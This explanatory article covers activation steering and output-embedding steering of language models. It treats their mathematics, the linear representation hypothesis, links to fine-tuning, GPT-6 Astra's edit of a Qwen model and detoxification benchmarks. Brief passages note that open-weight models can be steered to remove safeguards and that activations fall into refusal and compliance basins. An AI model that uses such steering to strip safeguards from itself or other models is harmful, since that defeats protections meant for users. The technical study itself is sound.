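# Steering generative models at inference time by changing activations and output embeddings

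## How a generative model produces text and where it can be changed

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, sound or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, the kind behind chat assistants, produce text. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. People usually change a trained model's behaviour by rewording the input or training it further. Steering instead changes, while the model runs, either the numbers it computes between input and output or the vectors it uses to score possible next words. It leaves the trained weights unchanged.

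### One prediction, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which build up a prediction in layers. For example, a model might be given the text "The desserts were very" and have to supply the next word.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary, the model stores an input embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and it looks up the embedding of each token in the text. Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B uses 16,384 numbers per token, 126 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook.

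The list for "very" then goes up through the layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part compares the token with itself and with every earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. This is how the state for "very" comes to hold something about desserts. The feed-forward part works on each token separately: it multiplies the list by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the list:

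$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, or hidden state, which is the list of numbers the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, each reading from the sum and adding its output back. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. Most of the paper's analysis covers toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward part, so the details may not carry over to large models. The additive structure does, because it is built into the design. If a person adds a vector to the sum, the later layers process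 it along with the layers' own contributions.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state of the final token, here "very", and normalises it, which means rescaling it to a standard size. It then compares the result with a second set of stored vectors, the output embeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is that token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $u_t$ for the output embedding of token $t$, and $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalisation, the calculation, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in matrix form, is

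$$z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

For example, suppose each list has two numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and the normalised final state is (2, 1). If the output embeddings are (1, 0) for "bland", (0, 1) for "tasty" and (0.5, −1) for "small", the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the logit of "tasty" raises its probability to about 71% and lowers that of "bland" to about 26%, even though the logit of "bland" is unchanged. This happens because probabilities must sum to one, so making one word more likely always makes others less likely.

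Because the final state is a sum, each score, or logit, computed from it is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to split a logit into separate contributions from the input embedding, each attention component and each feed-forward part. A researcher can therefore work out how much of the score for "tasty" came directly from a particular layer, though the split is exact only if they treat the scaling factor in the normalisation as a constant.

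In the last step, sampling, the program either always takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The model keeps some of the attention part's results for earlier tokens in memory instead of recomputing them, so a change to one token's activations can affect many later tokens.

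### The places where behaviour can be changed

Suppose a hotel manager wants the assistant that answers guests' questions to sound more cheerful. Someone could make this change at several points in the process that generates its answers.

The first is the input text. Prompting means controlling a model only through the text it receives. The hotel puts a line such as "Answer warmly and cheerfully" before every conversation, perhaps with a few sample replies. This takes very few resources and no technical skill. But results can shift with the phrasing of the instruction and the order of the examples, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations*, a comparison of ways to adapt a model.

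Fine-tuning changes the weights. The hotel collects a large set of cheerful replies and continues the model's training on them. At each step, the training program measures how much probability the model gave to the actual next token and adjusts the weights to raise it. Afterwards the model is cheerful without any instruction. However, training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and the model can lose abilities it had before. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it, so an input $x$ gives $xW + xAB$ instead of $xW$. For a square matrix 16,384 numbers on a side, with $A$ and $B$ 16 numbers wide, LoRA adjusts about half a million numbers instead of the 268 million that full fine-tuning would adjust.

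Then there are the activations. The hotel's engineer runs the model on a batch of cheerful replies and a batch of flat ones, records the hidden states at some middle layer, averages each batch, and subtracts the flat average from the cheerful one. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the engineer adds to the activations to push the output towards a behaviour. This way of making one is called difference of means. While the assistant writes, the program replaces the hidden state $h$ at that layer with

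$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A larger $\lambda$ pushes harder, a negative one should make the assistant gloomier, and setting it to zero gives back the original model exactly.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes an early experiment from 2022 that introduced the term "steering vector" and used GPT-2, a tiny model by present standards. The researchers made a vector from the difference between positive and negative restaurant reviews and added it to "the desserts were very bland". The sentence came out unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty". The reverse vector, applied to a sentence praising the taste of something, also did nothing at low strengths. Higher strengths produced "the taste is bitter and bitter" and then plain repetition. These two illustrative sentences are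 little evidence of how often the method works, but they show why the strength has to be chosen carefully, since too little has no visible effect and too much degrades the text.

The term originally had a narrower meaning. In the 2022 work, a steering vector was one that made a frozen model reproduce a particular sentence word for word. The researchers tested adding such vectors at different points in the model and scored the match with BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. Vectors added at every token in a middle layer scored 100, those added at the input embedding scored 34, and those added at the output end, after all the layers, scored under 7. The last score is plausibly so low because a vector added there raises and lowers the same words' scores at every step, with no layers left to make its effect depend on context. A steady preference for certain words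 might well be enough to make text sound cheerful, which is a much less strict demand than reproducing a sentence.

The engineer can set that preference directly at the output, the last place to intervene, by shifting the output embeddings of words like "glad" and "wonderful" so that they score higher, or by adding a fixed amount to their logits. The fixed addition is the same in every context, whereas the effect of a shifted embedding depends on the hidden state. Output embeddings are trained weights, so changing them counts as steering only when the change applies to the running copy and the stored weights stay as they were. Many models use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, so a careless edit will also change how the model represents the words it takes in. Working at the output is simpler than steering the activations, which requires choosing a layer and a direction that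 suit the particular model and can damage fluency or reasoning. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) raises both drawbacks in presenting a method that works on logits.

Prompting is similar to steering because a prompt can influence the reply only through activations. The added words change what attention carries to later tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) analyses a prompt as an intervention on the hidden states. In this analysis, a prompt acts strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. This may partly explain why, as the paper acknowledges, steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting.

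To steer a model, someone must be able to change some of the numbers it computes while it runs. A user of a closed chat service cannot do this, because they can only send and receive text. The company that runs the service can, and so can anyone with a suitable computer and an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are free to download, run and modify. That includes people who want to remove the model's safeguards.

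### Where the idea came from

Adding and subtracting vectors to change meaning is older than chat assistants. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained vectors for single words and used this arithmetic to answer analogy questions. In the best-known example, from slightly earlier work, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands closest to "queen". Their search excluded the words in the question, which made the test easier, but their best model in one comparison still got only 55% of questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar exactly right. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) applied the same arithmetic to a generator of face images, using its latent codes, the lists of numbers from which it draws each picture. Single examples gave unstable results,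 but averaging three examples of each concept made them stable. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) then used difference of means in its present form, for example by subtracting the average code of faces without eyeglasses from the average code of faces with them. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, built a "smile vector" the same way and found a problem that steering still has, which is that a difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Removing a smile also made the face look more male, because about 40% of the men in the photographs behind the vector were smiling, compared with 53% of everyone else. Balancing the two groups before averaging fixed this.

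### What different studies can settle

None of this implies that steering a modern language model works well, and the relevant studies answer different questions. Mathematical analysis can establish how an added vector must change the next word's probabilities if the model meets certain assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether real models meet them. In a controlled experiment, researchers run one model on the same inputs with and without the change, which can show that the change caused a difference in that model on that task. They have done this with output embeddings, with hidden layers, and with models that produce images, speech or robot movements.

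Steering can have an effect without being the best tool for a task. Benchmarks therefore compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks with the same scoring. Other studies measure how much fluency or general ability a model loses when it is steered, and whether steering adds anything to a good prompt or further training. Both kinds of evaluation tend to report averages, so reliability tests measure how often a vector fails or backfires on individual inputs and whether it still works on new topics.

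University researchers mostly experiment on models small enough for them to run. Usually only developers, and the government bodies they give access to, can test whether the findings hold for the most capable systems. Laboratory results also can't establish what people do with steering, which requires evidence of actual use, both harmful and beneficial.

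## The mathematics of steering: what an added vector does to the next word

A short formula gives the effect of steering at the last layer of a language model. No such formula exists for earlier layers, where people rely on approximations, experiments, and a hypothesis about how models represent concepts.

### Adding a vector to the final state

Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation, so that token $t$ has the logit $z_t = u_t \cdot h$. Now add a steering vector $v$ with strength $\lambda$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the new logit is

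$$z'_t = u_t \cdot (h + \lambda v) = z_t + \lambda\,(u_t \cdot v)$$

Adding $v$ shifts each token's logit by a fixed amount, which is positive for tokens whose output embeddings point the same way as $v$ and negative for those whose embeddings point the opposite way.

Probabilities are messier, because softmax divides by a total that includes every token in the vocabulary. But that total cancels when one probability is divided by another. The ratio $p_x/p_y$, the odds of token $x$ over token $y$, equals $e^{z_x - z_y}$, so steering changes it to

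$$\frac{p'_x}{p'_y} = \frac{p_x}{p_y} \times e^{\lambda\, v \cdot (u_x - u_y)}$$

The multiplier doesn't contain $h$, so the vector multiplies the odds of $x$ over $y$ by the same number whatever the preceding text is. Doubling the vector's strength squares that number, and reversing the vector replaces it with its reciprocal.

For example, suppose a model has three words in its vocabulary, with output embeddings (2, 1) for "good", (2, −1) for "bad" and (0, 0) for "chair". At the state $h = (1, 0)$, the logits are 2, 2 and 0, so "good" and "bad" are equally likely. Adding 0.5 times the vector (0, 1) gives the state (1, 0.5) and the logits 2.5, 1.5 and 0. The odds of "good" over "bad" rise from 1 to $e^1$, or about 2.72. The probability of "good" rises from 47% to 69%, and the probability of "bad" falls from 47% to 25%.

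The effect of a constant multiplier on the text depends on the starting odds. If "good" and "bad" are equally likely, multiplying the odds of "good" over "bad" by 2.72 makes a noticeable difference. If the context makes "bad" a million times likelier, the same multiplier makes no difference that a reader would see.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* that a vector added here acts much like a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. The vector is less flexible, though, because for Llama 3.1 405B it has only 16,384 numbers, while setting each token's bonus independently would take about 128,000. Tokens with similar embeddings therefore get similar bonuses, whether or not the engineer wants that.

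### Transforming the output embeddings

Han and colleagues instead change the embeddings themselves. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces every output embedding $u_t$ with $(I + \varepsilon W)u_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $W$ is a square matrix learned from examples of the desired style, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. A matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if it is transposed, so

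$$\big((I + \varepsilon W)\,u_t\big) \cdot h = u_t \cdot \big((I + \varepsilon W^{\top})\,h\big)$$

Transforming all the embeddings therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving them unchanged and adding $\varepsilon W^{\top} h$ to the final state. The added vector now depends on $h$.

In the three-word example, let $W$ send any pair $(x, y)$ to $(y, 0)$, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.5. The embedding of "good" becomes (2.5, 1), that of "bad" becomes (1.5, −1), and "chair" stays where it was. Here are the odds of "good" over "bad" at four different states:

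| Final state $h$ | Unsteered | Vector 0.5 × (0, 1) added | Embeddings transformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| (0, 1) | 7.39 | 20.1 | 7.39 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |

At (1, 0) the two methods have the same effect. At (2, 0) the transformation pushes harder, at (0, 1) it does nothing, and at (−1, 0) it favours "bad". This dependence on the state makes the method more expressive. A well-trained $W$ can push towards a cheerful word where a judgement is about to come and leave the other words unchanged. For the same reason, it can push the wrong way in a context unlike those it was trained on.

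Han and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a change of style is equivalent to a linear transformation of the output embeddings, and that adding a fixed bonus to each token's logit can't express every such change. The assumptions matter because each logit is still a linear function of $h$ after the transformation, so the transformation can't produce a change of style that depends on $h$ in a more complicated way.

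He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, use a more restricted version of the same algebra. They find a few directions in the final state that separate good replies from bad ones, and shrink or flip the part of the state that lies along them. For a single direction $d$ of length one, the new state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(d \cdot h)\,d$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes that part of the state, and a value above 1 reverses it. A state with no component along $d$ doesn't change. The same calculation describes a temporary edit of the output embeddings, which is how He and colleagues present it.

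### What the normalisation does

This assumes that the engineer adds the vector after the final normalisation. If the vector is added just before it, the formula needs a correction, because the rescaling depends on the size of the sum of the activation and the vector.

When the state is normalised after steering, the same added vector has less effect on a longer state. For example, a simplified normalisation that divides the state by its length turns both (4, 0) and (8, 0) into (1, 0), so the unsteered model makes identical predictions from them. If we add (0, 2) to each state before normalising, the first becomes about (0.89, 0.45), which gives odds of 2.45 for "good" over "bad". The second becomes about (0.97, 0.24), which gives odds of only 1.62.

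The odds also have a ceiling of 7.39, which they approach as the strength grows and the normalised state nears (0, 1). At that limit, the original state no longer has any effect, so the model would give the same probabilities whatever the text said. Real normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned number, and some versions subtract the average first, but both effects remain.

### Earlier layers and the linear representation hypothesis

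Most steering happens in the middle of the model. Suppose the engineer adds $\lambda v$ to the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The vector itself is still in the sum at the end, but each later layer reads the altered stream and so adds something different from what it would have added otherwise:

$$h'_L = h_L + \lambda v + (\text{changes in what the later layers add})$$

The term $\lambda v$ acts on the logits in the way described above, apart from the normalisation. The changes in the later layers have no simple formula because the feed-forward parts apply non-linear functions, the attention parts compare the altered token with the others, and the results of both depend on the text. For a very small $\lambda$, the final state moves by approximately $\lambda J v$, where $J$ is a matrix of rates of change, but $J$ is different for every text and people often use larger values of $\lambda$.

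The later layers can also counteract the added vector. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took activations from ordinary text in models with seven or eight billion weights and moved each one around a circle. They passed the points on each circle through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. The layers squeezed neighbouring points together near a natural activation and pulled them apart between two natural activations. The researchers compare this to a landscape of basins, in which an activation rolls back after a small push but goes over a ridge after a larger one.

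In Llama 3 8B Instruct, researchers found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying with it. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If this picture is right, steering in the middle layers should often have a threshold, so doubling the strength may not double the effect. The early experiment with restaurant reviews showed such a threshold.

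Without a formula, engineers usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis to expect that a vector added at layer 15 will make text cheerful. This hypothesis claims that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If cheerfulness is a direction at layer 15, and the later layers already convert a larger component in that direction into more cheerful words, then an engineer can add the vector without working out what those layers compute.

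Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, split the idea into two parts in July 2024. The first is composition as addition, where a model represents "feedback in an informal style" by adding the vector for feedback to the vector for informal style. The second is intensity as scaling, where a longer vector means that the concept is stronger or that the model is more confident it applies. If both hold, they justify most of what people do with steering vectors, which is to add them together and scale them.

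Two findings support the hypothesis. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding vectors often changes behaviour in the intended way. But both findings would also hold if models were only roughly linear, or linear for some concepts and not others.

### Hewitt's counterexamples

In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University published two experiments on these two parts in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt used gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to search for steering vectors with unusual properties.

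The first experiment produced a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which the vector steers towards that task and none of the others. Increasing the vector's strength can therefore change which behaviour the model shows, instead of just intensifying the same one.

The second experiment produced two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward a third task unrelated to either. If adding the vectors added their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours together.

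Hewitt takes these results as evidence of highly non-linear processing. They may well be, but something similar can happen even at the last layer, where the effect on the logits is linear. Suppose three words start with equal logits. One vector raises "red" by 10 and "green" by 6. Another raises "blue" by 10 and "green" by 6. Used alone, each vector gives its own colour a probability of about 98%. Used together, they raise "red" and "blue" by 10 and "green" by 12, so "green" becomes the most likely word, at 79%. Changing a vector's strength can also change which word is most likely, since a word that starts far behind but gains quickly will overtake the others as the strength increases. Whole tasks are more complicated than single words, so this may not be how Hewitt's vectors work. In either case, we can't assume that a vector tested alone at one strength will have the same effect at another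 strength or in a mixture.

The obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt deliberately searched for strange directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, using a method that is very good at finding whatever it is used to search for. The hypothesis is about the directions that represent a model's concepts. It need not imply that every direction represents a concept, and a vector built to have strange effects may tell us nothing about one made by difference of means.

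Hewitt disagrees and sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object, and so is a vector from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned list. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better and damage text quality less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

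Finlayson and colleagues may have part of such a test. They measured how much the next layers lengthened an activation, and at the best layers this separated natural activations almost perfectly from artificial ones with similar statistics. Their test applies to activations, not to steering vectors, but a researcher could run it on an activation after adding one of Hewitt's vectors. If the test classified the result as artificial, but classified activations changed by ordinary steering vectors as natural, that would be some evidence for the objection.

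Until then, the objection seems good enough to defend a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions. Hewitt acknowledges that the experiments don't rule this out. The strong version, in which every concept is a direction and engineers can rely on this, is harder to defend. Hewitt recommends expecting that a model may respond to any intervention in a complex way, and putting the effort into testing what the intervention does. That seems right however the argument about naturalness is resolved.

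The 2024 forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* casts doubt on the idea that each behaviour has a single direction. It describes more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each make a model write code. They can't all be close to one true "code" direction. The squared cosines of the angles between 800 such vectors and any single direction add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine is no more than about 0.035. Either each vector works through a tiny overlap with the true direction, or the model can produce the same behaviour in many ways. So a vector that works doesn't prove that anyone has found where the model stores the concept.

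### When steering is the same as changing the weights

Steering doesn't change the trained weights, but it sometimes has the same effect as changing them. The simplest case is adding a fixed vector at every token. Many neural networks have bias terms, which are trained numbers that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Adding $\lambda v$ to a layer's output is the same as adding $\lambda v$ to its bias, so an engineer could save the vector into the model file and get the same text. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) takes this view of steering vectors that are trained instead of computed from averages.

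A change to a model's weights can also act as an added vector. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) shows this in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model with no bias terms. Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and about 140,000 of them. Most of the change was in weights that multiply an almost constant number in each of the first three layers. The products are also almost constant, so the edit acted as the bias that the model lacked. Adding three fixed vectors and leaving the weights unchanged made the model as accurate as editing only the weights that multiply those almost constant numbers.

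Most weight changes are not like this, because their effect depends on the input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how close steering can come to them. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the two matrices of a feed-forward part, and $\varphi$ the non-linear function between them. (The models they study have a third matrix, but the argument is the same.) If someone changes the incoming state by a small amount $\Delta h$, the output changes by about

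$$M_2\big[\varphi'(M_1 h) \odot (M_1\,\Delta h)\big]$$

where $\varphi'$ is the slope of the function and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If they make small changes to the two matrices instead, the output changes by about

$$M_2\big[\varphi'(M_1 h) \odot (\Delta M_1\, h)\big] + \Delta M_2\,\varphi(M_1 h)$$

The expressions match when $M_1\,\Delta h$ equals $\Delta M_1\,h$, except for the last term, which comes from changing $M_2$. In general, no small change to the incoming state can account for that term, but a change to the output can, so Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the feed-forward part. They steer after its output has been added back to the residual stream, because the state at that point also includes the attention part's contribution.

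To match a weight change in this way, $\Delta h$ usually has to depend on $h$. Their main method is therefore a small trained function of $h$, and it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. A simpler version, with one trained vector per layer, averaged between 1.7 and 4.7 points below full fine-tuning over six tasks and four models. That is surprisingly good for such a crude method, although it fell 11.8 points behind on one long-context task with one of the models.

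Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, make the relationship more concrete by turning a fine-tuned model into a steering vector. They start with a LoRA adapter, multiply its weight change by a number $s$, and calculate how fast the hidden state moves as $s$ rises from zero. The answer is a direction, but a different one for each text. Its average over many texts is the best fixed vector:

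$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h_\ell(x_m, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}$$

This shows where a fixed vector falls short of fine-tuning. If the direction varies a lot from text to text, the average suits none of them very well. If the hidden state follows a curve as the strength $s$ rises, the straight line given by $v$ moves away from the curve, with an error that can grow with $s^2$. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors. Adila and colleagues also warn that their equivalence may not hold when the changes are large.

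How much the average captures depends on what the fine-tuning taught, and for narrow training it can capture a great deal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the training. Adding the difference to the model's activations produced text similar in format and content to the training data. But *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that a weight change made by subtracting one small fine-tune from another often generalises further than activation steering before it harms general abilities. A fixed vector can therefore leave out a useful part of a weight change.

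*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence is mathematically equivalent to a temporary change in the model's weights, and uses it to explain where steering vectors come from. Adila and colleagues also credit Bigelow and co-authors (2025) with linking steering to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

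The last-layer formula suggests one way to think about that link. In Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by a number that measures the strength of the evidence. Steering at the last layer applies exactly the same arithmetic to the odds of one word over another. A vector would then resemble a piece of evidence with a fixed weight, while the weight of an example in a prompt depends on how well it fits the rest of the text. Experiments would have to show whether the comparison also describes what happens in the middle of a model.

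### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In November 2026 people began to argue publicly about these equivalences. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without any gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as a sign that language models can read and write the weights of other networks directly.

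Qwen's main problem was that it repeated the same few lines until it reached its length limit, so it never gave an answer. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) examined the edit and Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It then computed a difference-of-means vector for looping from the activations on the two groups.

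Astra then wrote the vector into the weights. The feed-forward part of a layer ends with a matrix, and its output is a weighted sum of that matrix's columns. Let $d$ be the looping direction, scaled to length one. Astra replaced a column $w_j$ with

$$w_j - \alpha\,(d \cdot w_j)\,d$$

This is the same operation that He and colleagues apply to the final state. With $\alpha = 1$ the column no longer pushes towards looping, and with a larger value it pushes away from it. Astra tried this on all the columns in two layers, using practice problems. The original model solved about 9% of them. Accuracy rose to 33% with $\alpha = 1$ and to 48% with $\alpha = 3$, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used $\alpha = 6$ on just 64 columns in each layer and reached 55%.

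Every edited column changes by some multiple of $d$, so the whole edit to a layer comes down to one direction and a list of multiples, $r$. If $m$ is the list of numbers that the matrix receives for the current token, the edit adds

$$(r \cdot m)\,d$$

to the residual stream. The direction is always the same, and the strength depends on what the model is processing. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, therefore describe the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering. The algebra bears them out. Saved in the model file, the edit is a change of weights; if a program added $(r \cdot m)\,d$ while the model ran, it would be steering, and the output would be the same.

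Seeing the edit as steering also made it easier to improve. Wang and colleagues got better results by training the part that sets the steering strength. Barry noticed that choosing $r$ is a standard optimisation problem, where the aim is to steer strongly on tokens inside a loop and hardly at all on productive ones. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing $r$ by trial and error. Barry's program solved the problem in a couple of runs of about a minute each. The resulting edit changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

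An added vector can provide much of the benefit even if it doesn't depend on the context. Syed's gradient-based edits, which behave largely like constant vectors, scored about 46% when Qwen could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, compared with 52% for Astra's edit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Syed's edits scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's raised the score at the longer limit to 62%, so the two were not simply fixing the same problem.

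Astra's work is still impressive. Its prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, as Wang and colleagues note, but didn't say how to fix it. Astra confirmed that looping was a serious problem, designed the test texts and carried out the repair. But Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the announcement doesn't distinguish this experiment, in which Astra wrote Python programs, from those in which it worked from raw weights. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) also mentions an audit which found that changing the model's configuration recovers much of the performance.

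The edit doesn't seem to have taught Qwen any mathematics. It also roughly tripled the model's score on an instruction-following test, as one would expect if looping had been lowering its scores on everything. When Astra tried to improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely loops, it made no meaningful difference.

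## Experiments that change output embeddings and word scores

An engineer can use the last-layer formula to calculate how a change affects the next word, but not to determine which change will make a whole passage politer or less toxic. The earliest experiments got that information from a second language model.

### Borrowing scores from a second model

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a model with 345 million parameters to control GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. They trained the small model on film reviews, each with a code at the start that marked it as positive or negative. While GPT-2 XL writes, the small model processes the same text twice, once after each code, and so gives every possible next token two probabilities. Bayes' rule turns these into $P(c \mid x)$, the probability that the text would count as positive if it continued with token $x$. The program then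 reweights GPT-2 XL's own probabilities:

$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\,P(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

Setting $\omega$ above 1 pushes harder.

Comparing two codes cancels out whatever they have in common. A model trained on film reviews assigns "cinematic" a high probability after either code, so the comparison doesn't raise that word's score. The small model tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it wrote by itself, but when it guided GPT-2 XL, the text still read like a book and had the intended tone. The method was also fast for its time, taking 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.1 for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the hidden states.

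DExperts, from 2021, uses two auxiliary models, one trained on wanted text and the other on unwanted text. DExperts subtracts the second model's logits from the first's and adds the result to the main model's logits, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* explains. For example, if the first model gives "idiot" a logit of 1 and the second gives it 4, the main model's logit for "idiot" falls by 3. The disadvantage of GeDi and DExperts is having to train the extra models and run them for every token.

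### LM-Steer: one matrix and a dial

LM-Steer, which multiplies every output embedding by $I + \varepsilon W$, needs no second model. Han and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the matrix $W$. They adjust $W$ to make wanted texts more probable when $\varepsilon$ is +0.001 and unwanted texts more probable when $\varepsilon$ is −0.001.

The toxicity experiment used online comments as training text, and these differ from most of GPT-2's training text in ways unrelated to toxicity. To capture those differences, Han and colleagues train a second matrix alongside $W$, whose sign stays the same for toxic and non-toxic comments.

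After training, $\varepsilon$ can be changed to adjust the strength of the steering. In a preliminary test, raising it from 0.002 to 0.005 and then 0.008 lowered the toxicity score from 0.473 to 0.370 and then 0.306, but made the text steadily less fluent. Han and colleagues chose 0.005. Their program makes the equivalent change to the final hidden state, which leaves any embeddings shared with the input unchanged. For GPT-2 Large, $W$ contains about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of the model's size. Generation took 1.24 times as long as without steering, compared with 1.98 times for DExperts and 2.94 for GeDi.

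### The detoxification test

For the main test, Han and colleagues took 10,000 harmless openings and generated 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, then averaged the highest score for each opening across all the openings.

| Method | Model size | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
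| GPT-2, unsteered | 117M | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| LM-Steer | 117M | 0.296 | 36.9 |
| DExperts | 117M | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 28.3 |
| Soft blacklist | 762M | 0.270 | 18.3 |
| DExperts | 762M | 0.314 | 32.4 |
| LoRA | 762M | 0.365 | 21.1 |

LM-Steer had the lowest toxicity at 762M parameters, but comparing that result with 0.527 is misleading because 0.527 is the score of an unsteered 117M model. On the 117M model, LM-Steer cut toxicity from 0.527 to 0.296, about as well as DExperts did. It also cut the toxicity of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, from 0.364 to 0.265.

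Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers often use low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Perplexity here was computed with GPT-2 Large, which is also the 762M model in the table, so the 762M rows may have an advantage over the 117M rows. Among the 762M rows, LM-Steer produced less toxic text than LoRA and the soft blacklist, but with higher perplexity.

Human readers found a smaller difference in toxicity than the classifier scores showed. Four students compared 50 pairs of continuations from LM-Steer and unsteered GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and GPT-2 less toxic in 19%, and called the rest ties. If every student judged every pair, that is 49 judgements to 38, a gap that could easily be due to chance. LM-Steer's continuations were as fluent as GPT-2's and stayed on topic more often. One likely reason for the smaller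 toxicity difference is that the classifier measure uses the most toxic of 25 continuations, whereas someone reading a single continuation of a harmless opening will usually find nothing toxic from either model.

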